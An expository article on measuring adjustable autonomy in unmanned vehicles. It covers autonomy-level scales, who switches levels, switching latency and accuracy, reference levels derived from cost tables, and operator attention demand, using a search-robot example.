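# Adjustable autonomy in unmanned vehicles: how to measure whether the right level is chosen

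## Levels of autonomy and who changes them

An unmanned vehicle is a powered machine, such as a ground robot, drone or submersible, that works in the physical world with no human operator aboard. Many of these vehicles have several levels of autonomy, from direct steering by a remote operator to carrying out a whole task alone, and can switch between them during a mission. Testing whether a vehicle is at the right level at the right moment requires knowing which levels are available and who or what chooses between them.

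### The vehicle and its operator

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) excludes missiles, rockets and artillery from its definition of an unmanned system, and counts a dual-use vehicle as unmanned only while it runs without a crew. It also includes the operator's control station in the system whenever the vehicle needs it to reach its goals. In that case, a confusing menu on the operator's screen is a fault in the system being tested, even if the vehicle itself works perfectly.

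In remote control, the operator commands every movement. This is usually called teleoperation when the operator sees the scene only through the vehicle's sensors. In supervisory control, the operator sets a goal or route, watches the vehicle carry it out, and steps in when something goes wrong. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) said automation had left many such jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. A teleoperated robot needs its operator's attention for the entire task, whereas a delivery robot, the example in the 2026 interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, needs orders only at intervals.

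Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act towards the goals that people assign to it. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020), in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles*, use the word only for machines that can choose among courses of action in the light of their situation, and call a machine that executes pre-programmed commands automatic. By that standard, a robot that follows a route drawn by its operator might not be autonomous. Measurement does not require settling this disagreement, because a level of autonomy is one of a fixed set of operating settings that differ in how much of a task the vehicle does without the operator. A vehicle has adjustable autonomy if its design allows the level to change during a mission.

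Take a ground robot that searches a damaged building for survivors while its one operator stays outside. It has three levels.

| Level | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick control | Steers continuously, watching the camera picture | Carries out each steering command |
| Waypoint travel | Marks points on a map, then watches | Drives from point to point around obstacles and stops at the last one |
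| Autonomous search | Marks the area to search and reads the reports | Chooses its own route, builds a map and reports possible survivors |

Responders at such a site want to know whether they can reach the victims, whether there is hazardous material, whether the ground is muddy and whether the structure will stand. The answers can differ from one room to the next, so a fixed level of autonomy is unlikely to suit the whole search. The 2020 paper *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* describes the trade-off in general terms. Full autonomy frees the operator's attention but can lead the robot into trouble, while full operator control is safer but may be less efficient. Joystick control may therefore suit rubble and autonomous search may suit open corridors, but this needs to be confirmed by measurement.

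### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Its ten levels rank the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, explains several levels of a similar ten-point scale. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the robot proposes a course of action, and the human can accept it or choose another. At level 6 the robot announces its decision and carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the robot decides and acts alone.

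The gap between steps 4 and 6 is larger than one would expect from their numbers. If the operator looks away, a machine at step 4 waits for an answer, while a machine at step 6 goes ahead without one. We can't assume the steps are evenly spaced, so an average of several steps has no clear meaning.

The search robot is hard to place on a single scale of this kind. In waypoint travel the operator decides where to go and the robot decides how to steer, so one number has to cover two different divisions of labour. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Autonomous search might then rate 10 for choosing a route but only 4 for declaring that a shape is a survivor, since the operator judges what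 the robot proposes. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Designers need this detail, and testers can use it to record which tasks each setting hands over to the vehicle.

Huang and colleagues' framework, ALFUS, came out of a series of 17 workshops that began in 2003 and were sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It rates a system on three axes: the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments it can perform them in, and its independence from humans. They justify the first two axes with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous because its task and surroundings are so simple. The group first called its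 central concept "levels of autonomy" and eventually renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". The older phrase remains in ALFUS only as the name of the third axis.

Each axis has its own measures. For the environment, one proposal is a ratio:

environmental complexity = possible choices ÷ choices that meet the task's objectives

On miles of flat, empty field, every move is acceptable and the ratio is 1. Where no move is acceptable, the ratio is infinite. Huang and colleagues added a separate grade for difficulty because a railway and a tunnel through rubble may both score 1, though the tunnel is far harder to drive. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle, for instance, counts as highly restrictive. Much of this was still in draft in 2007, and they had not yet defined several of the measuring scales.

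Independence from humans has more practical measures, such as the share of mission time the operator spends interacting with the vehicle. The summary scale runs from 0 for remote control to 10 for a system that needs almost no interaction, with three bands in between. In the lowest band, the human decides and provides waypoints, interacting 66% to 95% of the time. In the middle band, the human approves decisions and sets tactical goals, interacting 36% to 65% of the time. In the highest band, the human provides strategic goals, interacting 6% to 35% of the time.

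The search robot shows that these descriptions can disagree. Waypoint travel belongs in the lowest band by the operator's role, but an operator who marks five points and then watches for ten minutes may be interacting for a small fraction of the time, which suggests a higher band. The scale is adequate for stating what a buyer wants from a vehicle, but poor for describing what the vehicle is doing at a given moment.

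### The level at a given moment

Huang and colleagues distinguished between nominal and instantaneous ALFUS levels. People typically use the levels in the nominal sense, to characterise a vehicle or a task as a whole. The instantaneous level is the one in force at a particular moment, and it may change with mission conditions as far as the design permits. The working group listed the relationship between the two as an open issue.

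Studying adjustable autonomy requires knowing when the level changes, which no summary of the whole mission can show. Suppose the search robot works for 40 minutes, and its operator drives it by joystick for ten of them and leaves it alone for the other 30. The operator has interacted for 25% of the mission, which falls in the band from 6% to 35%. That figure is the same whether the operator took the joystick just as the robot reached a collapsed stairwell, or drove it down an empty corridor and left it alone on the stairs. ALFUS's usual scoring method has the same limitation, because it combines the scores of subtasks into weighted averages. To study switches, which are changes in the instantaneous level, a tester needs a record of which setting was in force at each moment.

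### Who makes the change

In operator-initiated switching, the operator changes the level of autonomy. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a prototype of this kind built at Brigham Young University, in which a person ran two small robots from a laptop over a wireless link. The operator chose from a menu of five levels. One was "dormant", and the other four differed greatly from each other.

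At the teleoperation level, the operator used a force-feedback joystick, but the robot treated the stick as a desired direction and weighed it against its own estimate of the risk. It held back from obstacles but gave way if the operator kept pushing. At the waypoint level, the software modeled each waypoint as attracting the robot until it arrived, and each obstacle as repelling it. Goal-biased autonomy, still an early design, let the operator mark a goal or a threat on the map, which then counted as one of several votes that decided the robot's next move. At full autonomy, the robot accepted no human input and could only wander and build a map.

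That last limitation illustrates Goodrich and colleagues' rule of thumb that a robot can handle a narrower range of tasks as its level of autonomy rises, so the highest level is not necessarily the best. They included several levels so that one person could run more than one robot. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B in effect adds a delay to the link with A. Robot A then needs a level with enough neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Apart from preliminary trials of the joystick mode, the experiments in the paper were still only planned, so it is useful for learning how such a system works but not how well people use one.

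The robots in this prototype could decide a good deal for themselves within each level, but only the operator could change the level. For example, when a robot holds back from a wall during joystick control, the level has not changed, because the current one already allows the robot to do this.

In vehicle-initiated switching, the system changes the level by itself. A simple example is an aircraft that turns for home when it loses contact with its operator. Goodrich and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an "interface agent", a program that mediates between the operator and the robots, changes a robot's level when it estimates that the operator's workload has left a set range. The program runs on the operator's laptop, but the change is still vehicle-initiated because the control station counts as part of the system. Judging controllers that switch by themselves is a separate problem.

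In mixed-initiative switching, either the operator or the machine can change the level of autonomy. Goodrich and colleagues use "mixed initiative" more broadly, for any system in which the machine may start a task without waiting for instructions, or end one that the operator started. They note that the operator of such a system may still have to make every change of level. When both parties can switch, the design must also make clear whose choice prevails. If the search robot leaves joystick control because it detects a slope, and the operator immediately takes the joystick back, the log will contain two switches in quick succession. A tester cannot interpret them without knowing which party made each switch and which had the authority to overrule the other.

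The end of a level needs the same care as its beginning. Some automation, such as autonomous search in the example, runs until a person stops it. In waypoint travel, the robot stops by itself at the last point. Someone then has to decide what happens next, but the setting remains waypoint travel until the operator or the system engages another level.

### The case against levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The task force that wrote it had reviewed many military-funded studies of the subject. Its main complaint was that level scales focus attention on the computer, when results depend on the computer and its operator working together. It also thought that programmes that had treated the levels as successive goals for developers had produced brittle designs that needed extra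 staff to cover the gaps. The scales also suggest that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission, and that it is at only one level at a time. Neither is generally true, because a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, each with its own division of work between human and machine.

The Board proposed a different framework for design decisions. Designers would use it to decide how to divide functions between the human and the computer at each rank of the command structure and in each phase of the mission, and to identify the resulting trade-offs.

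In a reply to Kaber, human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fit poorly with what people observe in practice. If so, a level's number is not a reliable way to predict how an operator will act at that level.

The Board's objection is persuasive as advice on design, but it has much less force against a tester, who needs only the discrete settings that one vehicle offers, not a theory of machine intelligence or a universal scale. The search robot has three levels because its control panel has three settings. Huang and colleagues leave the number to each programme. They give one possible set of eight levels and another of eleven, and the main contractor for the US Army's Future Combat Systems used five. Outside vehicles, *Levels of shared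 autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study of assistive robots, defines three levels for its own system. In the middle one, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there. By the Board's account, Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for the "state of interaction at any given time during a mission", and the problems began when others turned them into a roadmap. A tester who logs the setting in use at each moment is using levels for something close to their original purpose.

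Part of the objection still applies, because the search robot can be at two levels at once. If it drives itself between waypoints while the operator aims its camera by hand, "the level" has no single value. The tester then has to say which function the level refers to, such as driving, and either log the camera separately or count each permitted combination as its own setting.

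## What an operator's choice of level can show about the vehicle

A tester can use a log of the settings in force to measure how accurately and quickly an operator switches to the best level. Accuracy is how often the operator's chosen level matches the reference level, which earlier trials have established as the best for that part of the mission. Speed is measured by switching latency, the time between when the situation requires a new level and when that level takes effect.

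Both parts describe what a person did, but the tester wants to know about autonomy activation, which is whether the vehicle engages the level the situation requires at the right time. The search robot's operator stands outside the building and learns about the robot mostly through the control station. To choose well, the operator has to know what the robot is doing, what it cannot handle and how to change its level. So if operators choose the level quickly and accurately, the vehicle must be making its state, limits and controls clear enough for people to activate its autonomy when they need it.

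*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) proposed a measure of this kind, called "level of autonomy discrepancies". In its simplest form, the tester measures how accurately and quickly a person identifies the appropriate level. The paper treats activating the autonomy appropriately as a separate but related aspect of performance. The distinction is useful because an operator may know that the robot should be under joystick control but be slow to take the joystick, or decide against it. Fong, Kaber and colleagues had already used the same definition in a 2004 draft with the same title.

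Steinfeld and colleagues thought the measure most useful when experimenters know the best level for a task. They can then build test events that force a level, such as one the robot cannot complete unless a person helps it detect objects, and check whether the human and robot together reach that level. Their evidence that wrong levels cause failures was thin. It came from an unpublished collection of anecdotes about rover field operations, which suggested that some robots might not have failed if they had been able to enter the right autonomous state or their operators had ordered them into it.

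### From the event to the engaged level

Suppose the search robot is in autonomous search when it reaches a collapsed stairwell, where the reference level is joystick control. The times below are illustrative.

| Link | At the stairwell | Time | What the link tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation changes | The robot reaches the broken steps | Clock starts | Nothing yet |
| The vehicle senses it | A depth sensor registers the drop | 2 s | Vehicle |
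| The display shows it | A warning crosses the radio link and appears on the screen | 1 s | Interface and radio link |
| The operator notices | The operator looks up from a report of a possible survivor | 6 s | Operator and interface |
| The operator chooses a level | The operator rules out waypoint travel and settles on the joystick | 4 s | Operator, with help from the interface |
| The operator commands it | The operator opens a menu and selects joystick control | 2 s | Interface and operator |
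| The vehicle engages it | The robot stops its search routine and responds to the stick | 1 s | Vehicle |

The switching latency is 16 seconds, and only the three seconds of sensing and engaging belong to the vehicle alone.

Sensing the change is part of what Steinfeld and colleagues call a robot's self-awareness. This is how accurately the robot can assess itself, including its built-in limits, departures from normal operation and faults. The less a robot can detect its own trouble, the more closely someone has to watch it. But the operator can also notice a problem without a warning from the robot, for example by seeing broken steps in the camera picture.

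Switching back to autonomy tests a different ability. Once the robot has passed the stairs and entered an open corridor, autonomous search is the best level again. Nothing has gone wrong, so a system that only raises alarms will display nothing. To prompt the switch, the vehicle would have to detect that conditions are back within its limits. A robot could report faults well but detect this change poorly, and a trial that contained only emergencies would miss the weakness.

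A test of the display link covers the radio as well as the screen. Steinfeld and colleagues warn that delay, uneven transmission times and limited bandwidth can all distort measurements of how people and robots work together. Video compression, for example, may remove the detail an operator needs to notice a missing step. Thick building walls can also weaken the signal and make a good display look slow, although the walls, unlike the control station, are not part of the system under test.

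*Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) divides the operator's part of the chain into recognising a problem, making a decision and implementing an action, all of which draw on the operator's limited attention. The interface also affects all three steps. Six seconds to notice a warning could mean a tired operator or a faint warning. Four seconds to choose a level could mean poor training or a screen that doesn't show what each level can do on stairs. Two seconds to give the command might be mostly the time it takes to find the right menu.

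A vehicle may not engage a new level as soon as the operator commands it. Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a waypoint request and spends time computing a new collision-free path. Such a robot might engage waypoint travel more slowly than joystick control, for reasons unrelated to how clearly it communicates or how well its operator chooses. It might also fail to engage the level at all. The command log would then show that the operator made the right choice on time, but the log of engaged levels would show no switch, so a tester needs both logs to see the difference.

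Steinfeld and colleagues divide a similar interval, which they call intervention response time, into four segments: delivering the robot's request for help, noticing the request, understanding the situation and making a plan, and carrying out the plan. They start timing either when the robot first asks for help or when the operator first recognises the problem, so both versions leave out the time the robot takes to detect the trouble. A robot that hangs over the edge for a minute before it asks for help could still have a short intervention response time. Switching latency includes that minute because it is measured from the event itself.

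They also say that the first of the four segments reflects system performance and the other three reflect the interface design and the task. That seems to understate the operator's own effect on the later segments. Elsewhere in the paper they list training, motivation and stress among the factors that shape human performance, and any of these could lengthen those three segments.

### Where the measure fits among published metrics

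Pina and colleagues describe supervisory control as two connected loops. In one, the operator receives information about the vehicle and the mission and adjusts the vehicle through its controls. In the other, the vehicle acts on the world through its actuators and gathers feedback through its sensors. They sort metrics into five classes, which would apply to the search robot as follows:

- Mission effectiveness covers how many survivors the team finds.
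- Platform behaviour covers how reliably the robot detects a drop.
- Human behaviour covers how quickly and correctly the operator responds.
- Human behaviour precursors are the conditions behind that response, such as workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on), self-confidence and fatigue.
- Collaboration covers how well the operator and the robot work together, and in larger teams also how well people work with people and robots with robots.

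The time and accuracy of an operator's choice fit best under human behaviour. Whether the right level takes effect is closer to collaboration, since it depends on both loops. Neither directly measures platform behaviour, the class that contains most of what the tester wants to know.

Pina and colleagues recommend at least one metric from each class, partly because of their review of past experiments in their own laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laboratory had fairly consistently measured mission effectiveness and human behaviour, the latter through reaction times and decision accuracies. It had also collected many correlated metrics that added little. But it had neglected to measure how operators allocated their attention and collaborated with the machines, although supervisory control was its main subject. A tester who records only switching latency and accuracy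 would repeat this omission, since switching latency is a reaction time and switching accuracy is a decision accuracy.

Steinfeld and colleagues use a simpler division into system, operator and robot. Their operator metrics are situation awareness, workload and the accuracy of the operator's mental model of the device. Their robot metrics are self-awareness, awareness of humans, and autonomy, which they recommend measuring by neglect tolerance. They list level of autonomy discrepancies separately from all three, among the metrics for managing people and robots, beside intervention response time and "fan out", the number of similar robots that one person can control effectively. They say that this metric combines several factors, including situation awareness and trust, and call it "a good indicator of system efficiency". This claim concerns the human and robot together, and is weaker than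 the inference about the vehicle.

Effectiveness, one of their system metrics, can conflict with the switching measure. It is the percentage of a mission that the team accomplishes with the designed autonomy, so a system that is supposed to be fully autonomous but needs human intervention 20% of the time is only 80% effective. But the search robot's operator should take the joystick at the stairwell, and a tester who counted every intervention as a shortfall would penalise the operator for making that required switch. The two metrics are consistent only if the designed autonomy includes joystick control on stairs.

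*Survey of metrics for human-robot interaction* (Murphy and Schreckenghost, 2013) found a similar imbalance across the field. It sorted 42 metrics from 29 papers by what each directly measured. Seven measured the human, six the robot and 29 the system. Many of the metrics had no general method of measurement, and researchers often inferred system metrics from observations of the robot or the human, which introduced noise and error. The survey also concluded that the metrics then available did not help determine which autonomous capabilities suit which tasks. A tester therefore cannot expect a general-purpose metric to supply the reference levels.

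### A metric without a formula

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed more than 100 metrics and found "level of autonomy discrepancies" hard to classify. They list it among machine metrics that are difficult to measure and have no quantitative representation yet, then among team metrics as "autonomy discrepancies", and again under its longer name in a table of efficiency metrics. It is not one of the ten common metrics they recommend.

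The phrase "no quantitative representation" needs some caution, because the same list includes collision count, which is a number. Switching latency in seconds and the percentage of correct choices are also numbers. The review does not provide an agreed formula for combining them into a score, which depends on how the tester designs the trial.

The review cites three works for its whole list of hard-to-measure machine metrics, without matching each metric to its source. They are a 2014 paper by Harriott and colleagues on human interaction with robot swarms, the 2008 report by Pina and colleagues, and a 2010 paper on measuring performance in real time under adjustable autonomy. The review cites Steinfeld and colleagues elsewhere but not for this list, even though their paper defines a metric with this name. Their definition concerns how well a human identifies a level, so the "machine" label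 is hard to defend.

Damacharla and colleagues also say that autonomy discrepancies can be evaluated only after the mission, though they add that newer prediction models might make real-time measurement possible. The restriction makes sense when people can work out the best level only in hindsight. In a scripted trial, the tester sets the reference level for the stairwell beforehand, so a computer could compare it with the level in use while the robot is still on the stairs.

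One of the ten recommended metrics comes close to the switching measure. Under human error, the review defines a mode error as a difference between the actual and the intended mode of operation. It arises when human and machine miscommunicate or the human selects the wrong mode. If the operator intends to use autonomous search on the stairs, selects it and gets it, the actual and intended modes agree, but the level is still wrong. If the operator selects joystick control and the robot carries on searching, the intention was right, and the mismatch is between the operator's choice and the robot's behaviour. Comparing the engaged level with the reference level catches both cases, and also recording the intended level allows them to be told apart.

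### What good and bad scores support

A good score is direct evidence that the operator, the interface and the vehicle together reached the right level in time, at least for those operators in those conditions. It is weaker evidence about the vehicle alone, because an operator can make up for what the vehicle lacks and score well even if it communicates badly. An operator who has studied the floor plan may take the joystick before the robot detects the stairs. Another may have driven the robot for years and know that its map freezes just before it gets stuck, although nobody designed the map to give that warning.

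How far a good score should change the tester's mind depends on how likely the same score would be with an unclear vehicle. Suppose that operators who know the building score well with 95% of clear vehicles and 85% of unclear ones. If the tester begins by thinking the two kinds equally likely, a good score raises the probability that the vehicle is clear from 50% to only 53%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

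Now suppose that operators who rely entirely on the display score well with 80% of clear vehicles and 20% of unclear ones. A good score then raises the probability that the vehicle is clear to 80%. The figures are hypothetical, but the comparison shows that a less knowledgeable operator's score can reveal more about the vehicle, even though that operator does worse on average.

*A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* notes that how well a vehicle performs does not necessarily show how well its operator performs, or the reverse. To infer the vehicle's quality from the operator's choices, evaluators must therefore also show that the operator could not have chosen so well without the vehicle's help. This requires trials that vary one part of the system while holding the others constant.

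A bad score shows that something went wrong but not where. Suppose the team succeeds only if all six links after the event work, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The team will then reach the right level about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). A team with five perfect links and one that works 74% of the time would get the same score, but it would need one large repair rather than small improvements to every link.

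Latency has the same problem, because different delays can add up to the same total. The search robot took 16 seconds, mostly because its operator was slow to notice the warning and choose a level. Another robot might also take 16 seconds, with eight to sense the drop, one to display it, one for the operator to notice it, three to choose a level, two to give the command and one for the robot to engage the level. A more prominent warning might help the first team, but it would do almost nothing for the second, whose main problem is the sensor.

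The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), in its framework for evaluating human-machine teams, recommends that testers examine the abilities of both the human and the machine, because either may cause a failure. These include the human's training, attitudes, workload and fatigue, and the machine's programmed knowledge of the mission, software and sensors. IDA also recommends that testers then examine how the two interact, because a capable operator and a capable robot may still fail together, for instance if the robot reports a slope in degrees and the operator has learned to judge slopes by eye.

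Pina and colleagues add that an operator's response depends partly on what happened before the event. An operator who has watched an empty corridor for 20 minutes may respond to a warning differently from one who has just steered around a hole. An operator's response latency could therefore differ between two runs with the same robot at the same stairwell.

The reference level itself may also be wrong. If autonomous search was the best way to handle the stairwell, an operator who left the robot alone made the right choice but got a bad score.

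## Finding the best level for each part of a mission

The best level of autonomy for each part of a mission depends on the mission's objective. When the search robot reaches a stretch of rubble, joystick control may get it across fastest, while waypoint travel takes longer but leaves the operator time to check pictures of possible survivors. The joystick is therefore a good choice for crossing quickly but may be a poor one for finding people.

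Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, let whoever defines the task choose the objective. Driving might be measured by travel time, and a search by the number of targets found. They point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer. This is a poor change if the robot should reach its target quickly, but could be a good one if it should study the rocks and trees along the way.

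The weights within an objective also matter. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme scored simulated rescue missions by the number of objects collected minus vehicles lost. They predicted that a package of extra autonomy and decision support would raise the score of an eight-vehicle team by 59%. Because the better-equipped vehicles would probably cost more, the researchers repeated the calculation with each lost vehicle counting double, and the predicted gain fell to 36%.

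### From a mission to a table of costs

Once the objective is fixed, a tester can establish the reference levels in four steps:

1. Divide the mission into parts within which driving conditions stay roughly the same.
2. Choose one cost to minimise, such as time, or a weighted sum of time, damage and operator attention.
3. Run every part at every level, without letting the operator change level during a run.
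4. Compare the costs, including the cost of changing level between parts.

Crandall and colleagues' rescue simulation suggests a rule for the first step. They sorted the vehicles' situations into states, separating two situations if they caused, or should have caused, different behaviour. They kept the list short, ending with 22 states, because each extra state needs more data. The same trade-off applies to the parts of a mission, since each additional part adds three conditions to the trial for a robot with three autonomy levels.

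Sensor data can help to draw the boundaries between parts of a mission. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich estimated the complexity of a robot's surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1, using the number of branching paths and the amount of clutter. Two of their simulated mazes scored 0.216 and 0.373, and the one with the higher score also looked harder. The estimates differed slightly between autonomy levels because the robot moved differently at each. A tester should therefore fix the boundaries before comparing levels, or the same area could be classified differently from one level to another.

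The third step needs practised operators, because otherwise the level they try last may look best just because they have learned the task. In the rescue simulation, people stopped improving after three practice sessions, so Crandall and colleagues gave everyone three before testing. Varying the order of the levels from person to person also helps. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had each participant carry out simulated drone reconnaissance at four fixed levels in rotated orders. Depending on the level, the drones offered no help, gave advice, acted only with consent, or acted unless the operator vetoed the action. Testing each person at every level avoids mixing differences between levels with differences between people, which happens when each person is assigned a single level.

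Evaluators should time each part of the mission to its end. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can be closing on its target rapidly while driving into a dead end, from which it will have to back out. Measuring its speed halfway would favour the autonomy level at which it made that mistake.

Suppose the search robot must cross a corridor, then rubble, then an open hall, and we judge its performance only by the time it takes. The figures below are illustrative average times in seconds.

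| Part | Joystick control | Waypoint travel | Autonomous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Rubble | 120 | 150 | 240 |
| Open hall | 200 | 105 | 100 |
| Whole mission at one level | 410 | 315 | 390 |

Waypoint travel is the fastest single level for the whole mission, at 315 seconds, but another level is faster in each of the three parts. Researchers who compared only whole missions would choose waypoint travel and not see that switching levels between parts could save time, which is the reason for having adjustable autonomy.

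### The cost of switching

Taking the fastest level in each part gives autonomous search, joystick control and autonomous search again, for a total of 270 seconds. But the robot has to change level twice. If each switch costs 8 seconds, the total is 286:

50 + 8 + 120 + 8 + 100 = 286

This is still the best sequence, and it saves 29 seconds compared with waypoint travel throughout. If each switch added more than 22.5 seconds, the robot would finish sooner by staying in waypoint travel for the whole mission.

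With more parts and levels, listing every sequence becomes laborious. It is easier to work backwards from the end of the mission. For each level the robot might be using when it enters a part, the tester finds the level that minimises this sum:

cost of the part + cost of any switch + lowest cost of the rest of the mission

In the hall, nothing remains afterwards, so the sum has only two terms. The table gives it in seconds.

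| Level on entering the hall | Use joystick control | Use waypoint travel | Use autonomous search | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick control | 200 | 113 | 108 | Switch to autonomous search |
| Waypoint travel | 208 | 105 | 108 | Stay |
| Autonomous search | 208 | 113 | 100 | Stay |

If a robot enters the hall in waypoint travel, the operator is right to leave it at that level. Autonomous search is the fastest level in the hall, but it would save only 5 seconds, and switching to it takes 8. The reference level therefore depends on the level already in use as well as on the part of the mission.

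The next step back is the rubble, where joystick control takes 120 seconds plus the 108 that remain from the hall onward, for a total of 228. The totals are 255 for waypoint travel and 340 for autonomous search. Joystick control is fastest even with an 8-second switch, so it is the reference level in the rubble whatever level the robot used before. At the start of the corridor, where the operator can set any level without a switch, the totals are 318 for joystick control, 296 for waypoint travel and 286 for autonomous search.

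To measure how long a switch takes, a tester can run the corridor and rubble together with a planned switch at the boundary, then subtract the times for each part alone. Both directions are worth measuring, because taking the joystick may require the operator to work out where the robot is and what is around it, while starting autonomous search may take a single click. The operator should know that the switch is coming, since the reference represents a well-executed change of level. Any delay in noticing the rubble should count in the operator's score instead.

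These calculations also assume that the level used in one part does not affect how long the next part takes. That could be false if, for example, the map from autonomous search made later driving easier. A few runs of the whole best sequence would reveal such an effect, because their average time would differ noticeably from 286 seconds.

### When two levels are too close to separate

The 5-second difference between waypoint travel and autonomous search in the hall may also be too small to measure. If the times at each level have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a tester would need about 250 independent runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 30-second difference between joystick control and waypoint travel in the rubble would take only seven or eight runs at each level.

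It rarely makes sense to use 500 runs to resolve a 5-second difference between levels. The tester can instead set a tolerance before the trial and accept any level whose total is within that tolerance of the lowest. With a tolerance of 5 seconds, a robot that enters the hall under joystick control may change to either of the other levels, since their totals are 108 and 113 seconds. For a robot that enters in autonomous search, the only acceptable level is autonomous search, because changing to waypoint travel would add 13 seconds to the total.

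The reference is then a set of acceptable levels for each combination of mission part and current level. A switch is required only if the current level is outside the set. A robot in waypoint travel in the hall needs no switch. Changing to autonomous search there would be unnecessary but would waste only 3 seconds, so it would be misleading to count it as an error as serious as autonomous search in the rubble. This is a reason to score the performance lost compared with the best sequence, as well as whether each choice was right or wrong.

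### How much attention each level needs

The tester can compare levels by time alone if the operator has nothing else to do. In most missions the operator also has reports to read or other robots to manage, so the tester needs to know how much attention each level takes.

Olsen and Goodrich start from neglect tolerance, which they illustrate with a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. After the operator looks away, the robot's effectiveness is steady for a while and then drops to zero. Averaged over many journeys with obstacles at different distances, its effectiveness declines gradually. Neglect time is how long this average stays above the acceptable threshold. Denser obstacles shorten this time, so a tester has to measure it separately in the corridor and the rubble.

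The other half of the calculation is interaction time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define it as the expected time a person must spend with a robot to bring it to peak performance. Together, the two times give the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

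If a robot needs 10 seconds of instruction and can then work alone for 30 seconds, its attention demand is 25%. One person could in theory run four such robots, giving each its 10 seconds in turn. Under continuous joystick control, the neglect time is close to zero, so the demand approaches 100%.

Olsen and Goodrich prefer the broader term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and timing an operator doesn't show whether they are thinking about the robot or daydreaming. They also caution that a longer neglect time may not reduce the demand. A robot that took orders written in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing them could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off.

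Attention can change which level is best. Suppose that crossing the rubble takes 120 seconds by joystick, all of which need the operator's attention, and 150 seconds by waypoint travel, of which only 50 do. If the tester values each second of attention at *w* seconds of mission time, the two costs are equal when:

120 + 120*w* = 150 + 50*w*, so *w* ≈ 0.43

Joystick control is better below that value, and waypoint travel is better above it. Whoever sets the objective chooses *w*, which trials of the robot cannot determine.

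With several robots, the best level for one can also depend on the levels of the others. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) treat a combination of levels as possible only if the robots' attention demands total no more than 100%. Joystick control might be the best level for robot A in the rubble, but the operator cannot use it while robots B and C each need a quarter of the available time, because it takes more than the remaining half.

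Measured neglect time can depend on the operator as well as the vehicle. One way to measure it is to give the robot a random goal and time how long it runs without an operator before its performance falls below the threshold. Olsen and Goodrich found that in practice users often noticed problems, such as a dead end, and intervened before the robot detected them. Their alternative is to measure the time until the user's next instruction, which reflects real use better but also depends on how much the user trusts the robot.

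In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a maze. Neglect times were much longer in the larger teams, although the robots were the same. People with few robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened neglect times, while people with many left them alone until they arrived. The larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the journeys were longer.

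This made it hard to use the simple formula to estimate how many robots one person could manage. The teams performed best with four to six robots, but the estimate rose almost linearly with the size of the team the researchers measured. Adding the time robots spent waiting for the operator made the estimates more consistent, but they were too low. A tester who plans to give each operator two robots should therefore measure attention with two robots, since results from one or eight may not apply.

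### Measuring performance and workload together

Crandall and Goodrich used secondary tasks to make operators neglect their robots, so that they could study the effects. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated ones through mazes, each using two of three levels of autonomy. At the first level, they steered by joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. At the second, called point-to-point, they told the robot what to do at the next intersection. At the third, called scripted, they placed a series of markers on a map for the robot to follow.

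Participants worked with a robot for as long as they wanted, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer kept them away for a set period, during which they controlled a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. The periods ranged from 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point and from 10 to 60 seconds for scripted, long enough for performance to approach zero. With joystick control, the computer instead ended each turn after 10 seconds, because participants had little reason to leave a robot that would stop as soon as they left.

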